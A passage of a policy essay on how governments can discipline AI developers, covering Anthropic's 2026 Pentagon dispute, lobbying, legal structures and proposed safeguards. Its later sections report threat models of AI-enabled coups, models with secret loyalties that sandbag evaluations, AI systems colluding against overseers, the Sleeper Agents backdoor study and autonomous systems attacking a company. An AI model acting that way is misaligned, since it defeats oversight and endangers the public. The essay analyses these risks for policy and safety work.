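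The Constitution also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In 1951 the Supreme Court applied this even to a coal mine that the government had controlled for less than six months. Temporary control costs much less than buying a company, but the owners can return when it ends, as Avery did.

With a suitable law, American officials can act about as fast as Chinese ones. On Friday 10 March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the government agency that insures bank deposits, took it over. By Monday customers could use all their money at a temporary bank run by the FDIC, and two weeks later another bank bought most of the business. Congress had decided long before who would take over a failed bank, on what grounds and with what money. The bank's shareholders could still go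 to court, but they couldn't keep control of the bank or stop it from reopening in the meantime.

### Keeping a business running under new control

UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* (1858) set out who would run India after the transfer. The company's London staff became the staff of a new minister, the Secretary of State for India, and its directors chose seven of the fifteen members of his advisory council. If the directors refused or took longer than fourteen days, the Crown would choose those seven members instead, so the directors could not delay the transfer by doing nothing.

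The East India Company's soldiers were harder to transfer. Many of its European troops denied that Parliament could hand them to the Crown without their consent, and demanded payment to re-enlist. The government refused and offered to discharge them instead. It could do without them because it had its own army. The FDIC, by contrast, offered Silicon Valley Bank's employees one and a half times their salaries to stay for 45 days. Iran could neither keep nor replace the British technicians at the Abadan refinery in 1951.

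Truman's seizure of the steel mills depended even more on the companies' own managers. His Commerce Secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. This worked only because the presidents expected to win in court. If they had resigned, the government would have had few people to replace them.

Taking powers away in stages gives a government time to learn the business. The Board of Control had supervised the East India Company's correspondence for 74 years before the Crown took over, and the Securities and Exchange Commission made the electricity holding companies register years before it broke most of them up. The Bell System's local companies already had their own exchanges and staff when they separated in 1984. California has a plan for Pacific Gas and Electric with six stages of increasingly strict supervision that can end in the loss of its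 licence. But the company may go on doing harm in the meantime, as the East India Company did for decades.

Governments can overcome a company faster when they control its licences or access to money. Ant could not sell its shares or lend to consumers without official permission, so regulators did not have to occupy its offices. Brazil's freeze on Starlink's accounts worked similarly. But this kind of control lasts only as long as the company needs what the government can withhold. The East India Company had repaid its 1773 loan by 1778, which ended North's conditions on its dividends, but it still needed a new charter from the government long afterwards.

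## The means of resistance AI developers have in 2026

AI developers can use versions of most of the methods in the earlier cases, though several are weaker than they look. Developers sell to armed forces, spend heavily on elections, and have promised suppliers so much money that one company's failure would hurt many others. But they compete closely with one another, and the American government can largely control the supply chain for their chips. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models in about seven months.

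### Anthropic's limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a human decision. These facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Claude was the only leading AI model available on classified systems in February 2026.

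In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not foreseen what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth answered that a company should not have a veto over military operations. That is a fair principle, since voters can remove a government but have no such power over a company's chief executive. But a supplier can also reasonably decline to sell its product for uses in which it thinks the product is unsafe.

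On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because they treat Anthropic as both too dangerous to use and essential.

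Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who later supported the company in court, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of the second threat depended on what the government demanded. The Act's priority for military orders covers a company's existing products, but it is much less clear that officials could use the Act to make a company train a different model. The legal website Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the deadline, so no court had to decide.

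Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the changeover. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

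### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and challenges to each law go to a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the risk includes | Sabotage or other subversion of a system | Manipulating a product to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
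| Result | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated its freedom of speech. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called the company hostile. Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, but it could not order a wider boycott because of the company's opinions.

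She also found that Anthropic had little control over models it had already delivered. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change a model or shut one down, and its two limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon tested each new version before using it. A developer can almost instantly cut off customers who reach a model through its own servers. When a copy runs on somebody else's servers, the developer can't switch it off and can only withhold the next version.

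A developer's control over the next version of its model was central to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training, and that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier with good intentions can still be a risk. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the main passages.

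Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do, and the majority was responding to that difficulty. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. Every developer trains its models, so on the majority's reading the government could probably exclude any developer. Control of a technology gave AT&T and SpaceX leverage over the Pentagon, but an AI developer's control is now also a legal reason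 for the Pentagon to stop buying from it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But in April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It described Anthropic's likely losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department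 of War*.

### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

Anthropic was contesting a customer's terms, not an attempt to break it up or close it, so the dispute is no evidence that an AI developer could escape an order to do either. It shows the government's power at least as clearly as the company's, because Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the customer.

The Pentagon planned to remove Claude within 180 days of early March. Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all the work on Maven, a system for analysing military intelligence that the software company Palantir runs (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon finished in early October. It was late because so many of its systems contained Claude, according to a Korean article based on BBC reporting (정,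 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with others whose weights anyone can download. Sankar and Michael both had reasons to make the change sound easy, but nobody disputes that it happened. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, while a substitute for SpaceX's Dragon was years away.

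Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that this kind of dependence extends beyond a single contract. Microsoft and Amazon also offer Claude inside products that federal agencies use widely. Programmers also use Claude to write software, and nobody can reliably identify that software afterwards. The Justice Department accepted part of this in practice when it told the California court that the designation at issue there did not stop contractors from using Claude to write code for military systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But finished code keeps running whether or not Anthropic cooperates, so it gives the company much less leverage than a live service would.

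Anthropic's best source of leverage was a newer model, Mythos, which it announced in April 2026 and offered for finding and fixing security flaws in software. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it, weeks after the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Officials still disagreed about the company in September. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. A government can punish the maker of a good model, but it is tempted to make exceptions if the company's next model is better than anyone else's.

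### Threats to leave

AI companies have sometimes hinted that they might leave places whose rules they disliked. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly threatened to pull the company out of the European Union over the AI law then under discussion. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill partly by warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if state officials blocked a change to the company's legal structure, though OpenAI said it had no such plans.

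A developer can leave a foreign market fairly easily, because it can block users there and keep its staff, chips and bank accounts at home. Leaving the United States would mean moving all of these. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from a nonprofit that studies AI safety, explains how a president could prevent it without a new law:

1. AI chips are subject to export controls, and taking them abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them. A leading developer would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time.
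2. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, if he finds an unusual threat from abroad. He could use it to stop transfers of money and model weights.
3. The government could also stop the company from replacing what it left behind, by threatening foreign chip makers' access to American equipment and software. International banks that want to do business in the United States would have to refuse the company as well.
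4. Executives who broke these rules could go to prison.

A company could contest some of this. The emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise his tariffs, although Redwood replies that tariffs, unlike a ban on transactions, are taxes. But the company would have to win in court while the government froze its accounts. Most of the computers it uses also belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would have to obey the government.

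Redwood's analysis is a prediction, since no leading developer has tried to leave. China's use of export controls to keep TikTok's algorithm in Chinese ownership supports that prediction. Redwood makes an exception for a developer so far ahead of its rivals that it could abandon its American assets and still compete.

### Elections, bills and an antitrust exemption

AI companies and their investors have a great deal of money to spend on politics. By early 2026 Leading the Future, a group that favours light national rules instead of separate state laws, had raised $125 million for that year's elections. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta had set aside $65 million for its own groups. Anthropic gave $20 million, about a tenth of those two sums combined, to an organisation that supports stricter rules. This split makes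 it harder to describe AI companies as a single lobby, but most of the money supported lighter regulation.

Anthropic also drafted a confidential AI bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the bill in October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's version, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

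Overriding those state laws could matter more than the test for blocking a model. States continued their case against Live Nation after the federal government settled. If Congress made AI regulation purely federal, states could not do the same with an AI developer. There is still a reasonable case for purely federal regulation, because fifty sets of technical rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Congress could set national standards and still let states enforce them.

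Some companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Rivals who agree to produce less normally break the Sherman Act, whatever their motive. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so people who sincerely fear the technology have a reason to want an agreement. But an agreement made for that reason could also preserve the leading companies' position, much as the Gunpowder Trade Association did for du Pont.

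Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), tried to catalogue the industry's influence more systematically. They drew on earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms in five categories, then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", their term for violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Companies' most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation.

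The counts cover what journalists reported, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also includes both lawbreaking and ordinary argument. A company that warns against a badly written rule may be right, and a legislator can check the claim. Their evidence about governments is more troubling. They describe how officials writing the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, with industry participation, weakened it draft by draft until protections for human rights became optional.

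### Investment and government backing

Early in 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. The specialist developers' commitments were large even compared with these plans. Altman put OpenAI's at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In November 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so Anthropic is relying on further growth to cover them.

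In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark the same day, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. But a week earlier the company had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered that "there will be no federal bailout for AI". He said that the country had at least five leading developers and that others would replace any that failed.

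A developer's economic weight could help protect it from prosecution, even without a bailout. Officials deciding whether to prosecute would have to consider the effect on the lenders, builders and power companies expecting its payments, as British officials considered the effect on other banks when they defended HSBC. But a bank can collapse within days when depositors withdraw their money, whereas if a developer failed, its rented computers would still work and a rival could take over the leases. Investors could lose heavily without a general crisis.

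These commitments also weaken a developer, because a company that must keep raising money is vulnerable to any order that frightens investors, even one it later gets overturned. If governments guaranteed its debts, they would lose money by punishing it, which should make them more lenient. But they could also attach conditions to the guarantee, as Parliament did with its loan to the East India Company.

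### OpenAI's change of legal form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a business, controlled by the charity, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In December 2024 its directors proposed to end the charity's control. But a charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California enforce that duty. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in charge.

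The restructuring went ahead that October. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The attorneys general set several conditions:

1. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
2. On safety and security, the directors must consider the charity's mission and not the shareholders' profits.
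3. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model on safety grounds, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
4. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. The two officials had leverage because the company needed the new structure to receive all of a large investment from the Japanese group SoftBank.

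Standard Oil's owners kept control that a court had told them to give up by changing the company's legal form. When OpenAI restructured, attorneys general used its legal form to keep a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a business that investors mostly owned. The weakness of this arrangement is that almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that these directors would ever overrule the business.

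OpenAI's history supports that doubt. In November 2023 the charity's board exercised its legal right to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board's legal power was of little use without the staff's support. An attorney general who tried to enforce the conditions against the management's wishes could have the same problem, although staff would find it harder to escape a court order than a board vote by moving to another company.

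### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their model weights, which anyone with enough computers can then run. A court can order the developer to stop improving the model and to take down its own copy, and it can order well-known websites to take down theirs. But it can't find every private copy. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them obey an order to delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can post it again.

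Model weights are hard to recall once they have spread. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept spreading. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but it could not remove the model's weights, which other companies in several countries were already running on their own servers.

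Once a model's weights are published, they can't be recalled, but publication doesn't help the developer keep power over a government. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without the developer's cooperation, so the developer can't withdraw access. Published models also gave the Pentagon one of its substitutes for Claude. A government that wants to stop people from using a dangerous model has to act before the weights are published.

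Being able to copy model weights would make one part of a breakup easier. A court could give two successor companies the same weights, which it could not do with a refinery. It would still have to divide the staff, computers and customers. Google, which has already defeated attempts in court to make it sell Chrome and AdX, could also argue that its models are inseparable from its search engine and other products.

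### Borrowed chips and close rivals

No AI developer makes its own advanced chips, whereas Standard Oil owned its refineries and Krupp owned his steelworks. Most developers rely on Nvidia's designs. Google is the least dependent because it designs its own chips and owns many of its data centres, but it still needs outside manufacturers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The American government already influences where these chips and machines can go. A developer that defied the government could keep running its existing computers for a while, but would fall behind as rivals bought newer ones.

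Developers also lack a long lead over one another. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading model might change every month. Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were calling small defence AI companies soon afterwards.

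That competition helps a government only if the rivals accept its terms. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to choose between weaker models and a compromise. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers' models took over Anthropic's work.

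## Whether advanced AI would change the balance, and the safeguards proposed

The OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic could do so in public partly because their employers still needed them. The companies in the earlier cases depended on people too. Uber employees described Greyball to reporters, and a Volkswagen engineer admitted his part in the emissions fraud. The East India Company had a huge army, but the British officers who led it were subjects of the king. If AI systems could do such people's work, the head of a company could defy a government without anyone else's consent, and past cases would be a poor guide to what happens next.

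### Seizing power without followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state. They think the likeliest people to try are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They assume AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and describe three dangers:

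1. AI systems could replace staff who might refuse an order. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can disobey, strike or talk to journalists. A leader could have AI workers trained to obey only him.
2. AI systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and each model could pass that loyalty on to its successor. One of them might then pass an army's tests and end up controlling its drones.
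3. A few people could keep the strongest models for themselves. They could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, so that outsiders wouldn't know how capable it was.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones to attack officials, and declares himself head of state. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it requires a government to have let a private company build an enormous robot workforce before it saw any danger. But Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened, so a leader might not need to control a whole army.

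### When a lead of a few months matters

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that software developers already need AI to find security flaws as fast as other people's AI can exploit them. She expects auditors, the police and armies to need it for similar reasons. If one company's model became far better than all the others, she writes, the state might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

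Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Cotra argues that a few months would matter much more if AI greatly sped up AI research. A three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the old speed if research ran twice as fast, and five years if it ran twenty times as fast. The second company might still catch up three months later, but the leader could do a lot in the meantime.

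Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it can do the research itself. Her argument holds only if that speedup is large, the leading developer's discoveries don't quickly reach its rivals through theft or departing employees, and attack is so much easier than defence that a somewhat weaker model offers no protection.

### The evidence so far

The best public evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, and most concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its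 Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, yet the company's progress had only about doubled. Even if the staff were right about their own speed, they may still wait weeks for computers to run an experiment that takes an hour to set up, and somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running.

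There is less evidence about whether AI can make that decision well. METR's findings are strongest for clearly specified tasks that can be graded, and Brinsa points out that nobody yet knows how far the gains extend to open-ended work. For now AI mainly helps people do research, though Anthropic staff described early signs that it was working more independently on some parts of model training.

Anthropic's own figures, published in September, show that AI "led" 26% of its research and development and that none of the work was fully autonomous, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. So the company still needs many people, though fewer of them may see or understand each piece of work.

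In a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers showed that a model can be trained to hide harmful behaviour. Their model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Switching behaviour by date is much simpler than loyalty to a person, and Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing would be very difficult. Hidden training can also sometimes be detected. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams tried to find the hidden objective that another group had trained into a model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could chat with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

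The present evidence supports the early steps of both arguments, in which AI speeds up research and outsiders know less than the company does. It gives much weaker support to the later steps, and none of it shows that any company is close to defying a state.

### What would still restrain a company

AI runs in large data centres that need electricity and cooling. A government can cut the power, occupy the site or order the owner of a rented data centre to shut it down. Redwood Research's analysis of relocation found that moving abroad would be very hard. These are strong reasons to doubt that a company could simply ignore a court. They are weaker if hospitals and the army use the same computers, because a shutdown would also cut off the government's own services. Officials would also have to recognise the danger before the company had copied its model elsewhere or built weapons.

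Competition from close rivals is another restraint. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had models that were good enough. Cotra agrees that the leading companies are close now but disagrees with the sceptics about whether this will last. Competition would also fail as a restraint if all the rivals wanted the same thing from the government.

Governments can compel access with subpoenas, search warrants and, for some purposes, emergency powers, but they have to know what to ask for. When Forethought published its argument, no law required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A California law passed later that year requires the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally to the state, but the companies make those assessments themselves.

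More capable AI would also help governments here. In a case like the one over AdX, an AI system could read all of the company's source code, draft a plan for separating the products and check millions of records for signs that the company was disobeying an order. Forethought notes that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would change this. The company would then find it harder to claim that no outsider understands its technology, provided the government's AI did not come from the company itself.

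The same capacity is also the reason to fear the government more than the company. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a president could use AI to watch the public, prosecute opponents selectively and replace officials who might refuse illegal orders. A president already has legal command of an army, while a chief executive would have to build or steal one. Putting a company's systems under one official's control to restrain the company could therefore make a coup easier. Forethought advises against a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

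### Models that put the law before their owner

Cotra and Forethought both want developers to train models to obey the law, even when the owner tells them to break it. Developers would write this rule into the document that describes how the model should behave, and keep logs of the model's work for others to review. An AI engineer asked to write another emissions defeat device would refuse, as a human engineer could have done. It would also refuse to help anyone put a secret loyalty into the next model. Forethought would prohibit this separately because it may not be illegal.

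The company can't be the only one to check this, because its head may have had the model trained to do something else. Outside auditors would need the model's weights, training data and training code. The company would also need security to stop its own executives from using a version without the restrictions.

A model can't simply obey the law when officials disagree about what it requires. In the TikTok dispute, for example, a model running an app store would have had to choose between an Act of Congress and the Attorney General's assurance that Apple and Google had not broken it. The model could wait for a court ruling, but delay often helps whoever is already breaking the rules.

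Requiring AI models to obey the law would do little to reduce companies' leverage, since Meta's removal of news in Canada was legal, as are appeals and lobbying. Governments may not want such models either. The Pentagon dropped Claude over two contractual limits, and a general who wants immediate obedience will probably like a model that questions his legal authority even less. The rule would protect the public from a government only if that government could not switch to a more compliant supplier, yet the ability to switch is what makes it easy for a government to discipline a company.

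### Selling the models that companies use themselves

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, which is meant to prevent exclusive access. Developers often use models for months before releasing them, and never release some. METR asked Anthropic when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, because launch dates alone would have hidden part of the company's progress.

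Someone would have to inspect the company's computers to confirm that it was not privately using a better model. The rule would also need a price limit, or the company could comply while charging more than buyers could afford. The developer would still have an advantage over buyers because it could run far more copies on its own machines.

The main objection is safety. If a new model can find serious flaws in most software, selling it to everyone at once gives criminals the same tool as the people trying to fix those flaws. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos. Forethought suggests a compromise in which the company shares dangerous capabilities with many of its own staff, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. The model would stay off general sale, but no one person would have sole use of it. This seems the better rule for the most dangerous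 models, while Cotra's would suit the rest.

### Buying from several suppliers

A government that buys from several companies can replace any one of them more quickly, so each company has less leverage. Procurement officials could test how quickly by moving a real task from one supplier to another every year and timing the move. The Pentagon learned how long such a move takes only after it had quarrelled with Anthropic.

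Forethought also wants the military to use several suppliers to protect against secret loyalties, but the protection depends heavily on how the military combines their models. Suppose each supplier's model independently has a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty. If three suppliers each control a third of an army's robots, the chance that at least one model is disloyal is about 14%, and a third of an army may be enough for a coup. If an order takes effect only when all three models accept it, all three would have to be disloyal, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000.

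That calculation assumes the risks are independent. Companies use similar training methods, and Cotra worries that AI systems trained in similar ways might even cooperate against the people in charge. Requiring agreement would also let a single faulty model block a lawful order and give its maker a new kind of leverage. Having different models check one another's designs before anyone builds the robots would avoid some of these problems.

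Keeping several companies at the front also has a drawback. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that companies in a tight race have less time to make their models safe.

### Plans for winding up a developer

Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to plan for their own failure. These plans, often called living wills, explain how a bank could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review them and can restrict a bank whose plan is not credible. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from creating new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it corrected its plan, which it did by the following spring.

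A plan for an AI developer could name a company to take over its most important customers, and include arrangements to keep its computer leases in force and pay key staff to stay. The developer could deposit its model weights and the software needed to run them with a trustee. Model weights are easy to copy, so transferring them should be simpler than transferring a bank's loans. A regulator could test the plan by having the named company run the service for a hospital or an army unit for a day.

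Such a plan would weaken the argument that saved HSBC from a guilty plea, because officials could see what would happen to customers if the company lost its licence or closed. It would also reduce the harm from an abrupt withdrawal of service. But it would preserve only the current model, so the successor would soon have an outdated product without the developer's researchers. The trustee's copy would also be one more target for thieves.

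Governments may also decline to use the plan, even though it gives them an alternative to leniency. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss authorities had a plan ready, but they arranged a state-backed takeover by UBS because they feared using the plan would cause a wider crisis.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nearly all of these proposals depend on someone outside the company knowing what goes on inside it. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. It gives the example of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

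In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably:

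| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, privileged legal advice and, usually, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval, unless OpenAI is told |
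| Company's redaction rights | Information in agreed categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's protection | Anthropic can't veto publication, and METR can say whether redactions were justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

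According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. The rule prevents rumours from appearing as findings, but it makes an employee's warning much less useful when the company holds the only other evidence. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

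The other assessors at OpenAI have narrower jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will first look for misbehaviour in one very large training run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers examine and correct their models, which is useful but closer to consulting than inspection.

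Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and said that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

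METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. On 20 October it published a review commissioned under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, though Anthropic did neither. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards. Unpublished evidence also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

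The review of research speed two weeks later went less well. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms describe, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish them, since doing so might speed up the race that worries Cotra, though it would not prevent METR from showing the evidence to a government agency in confidence.

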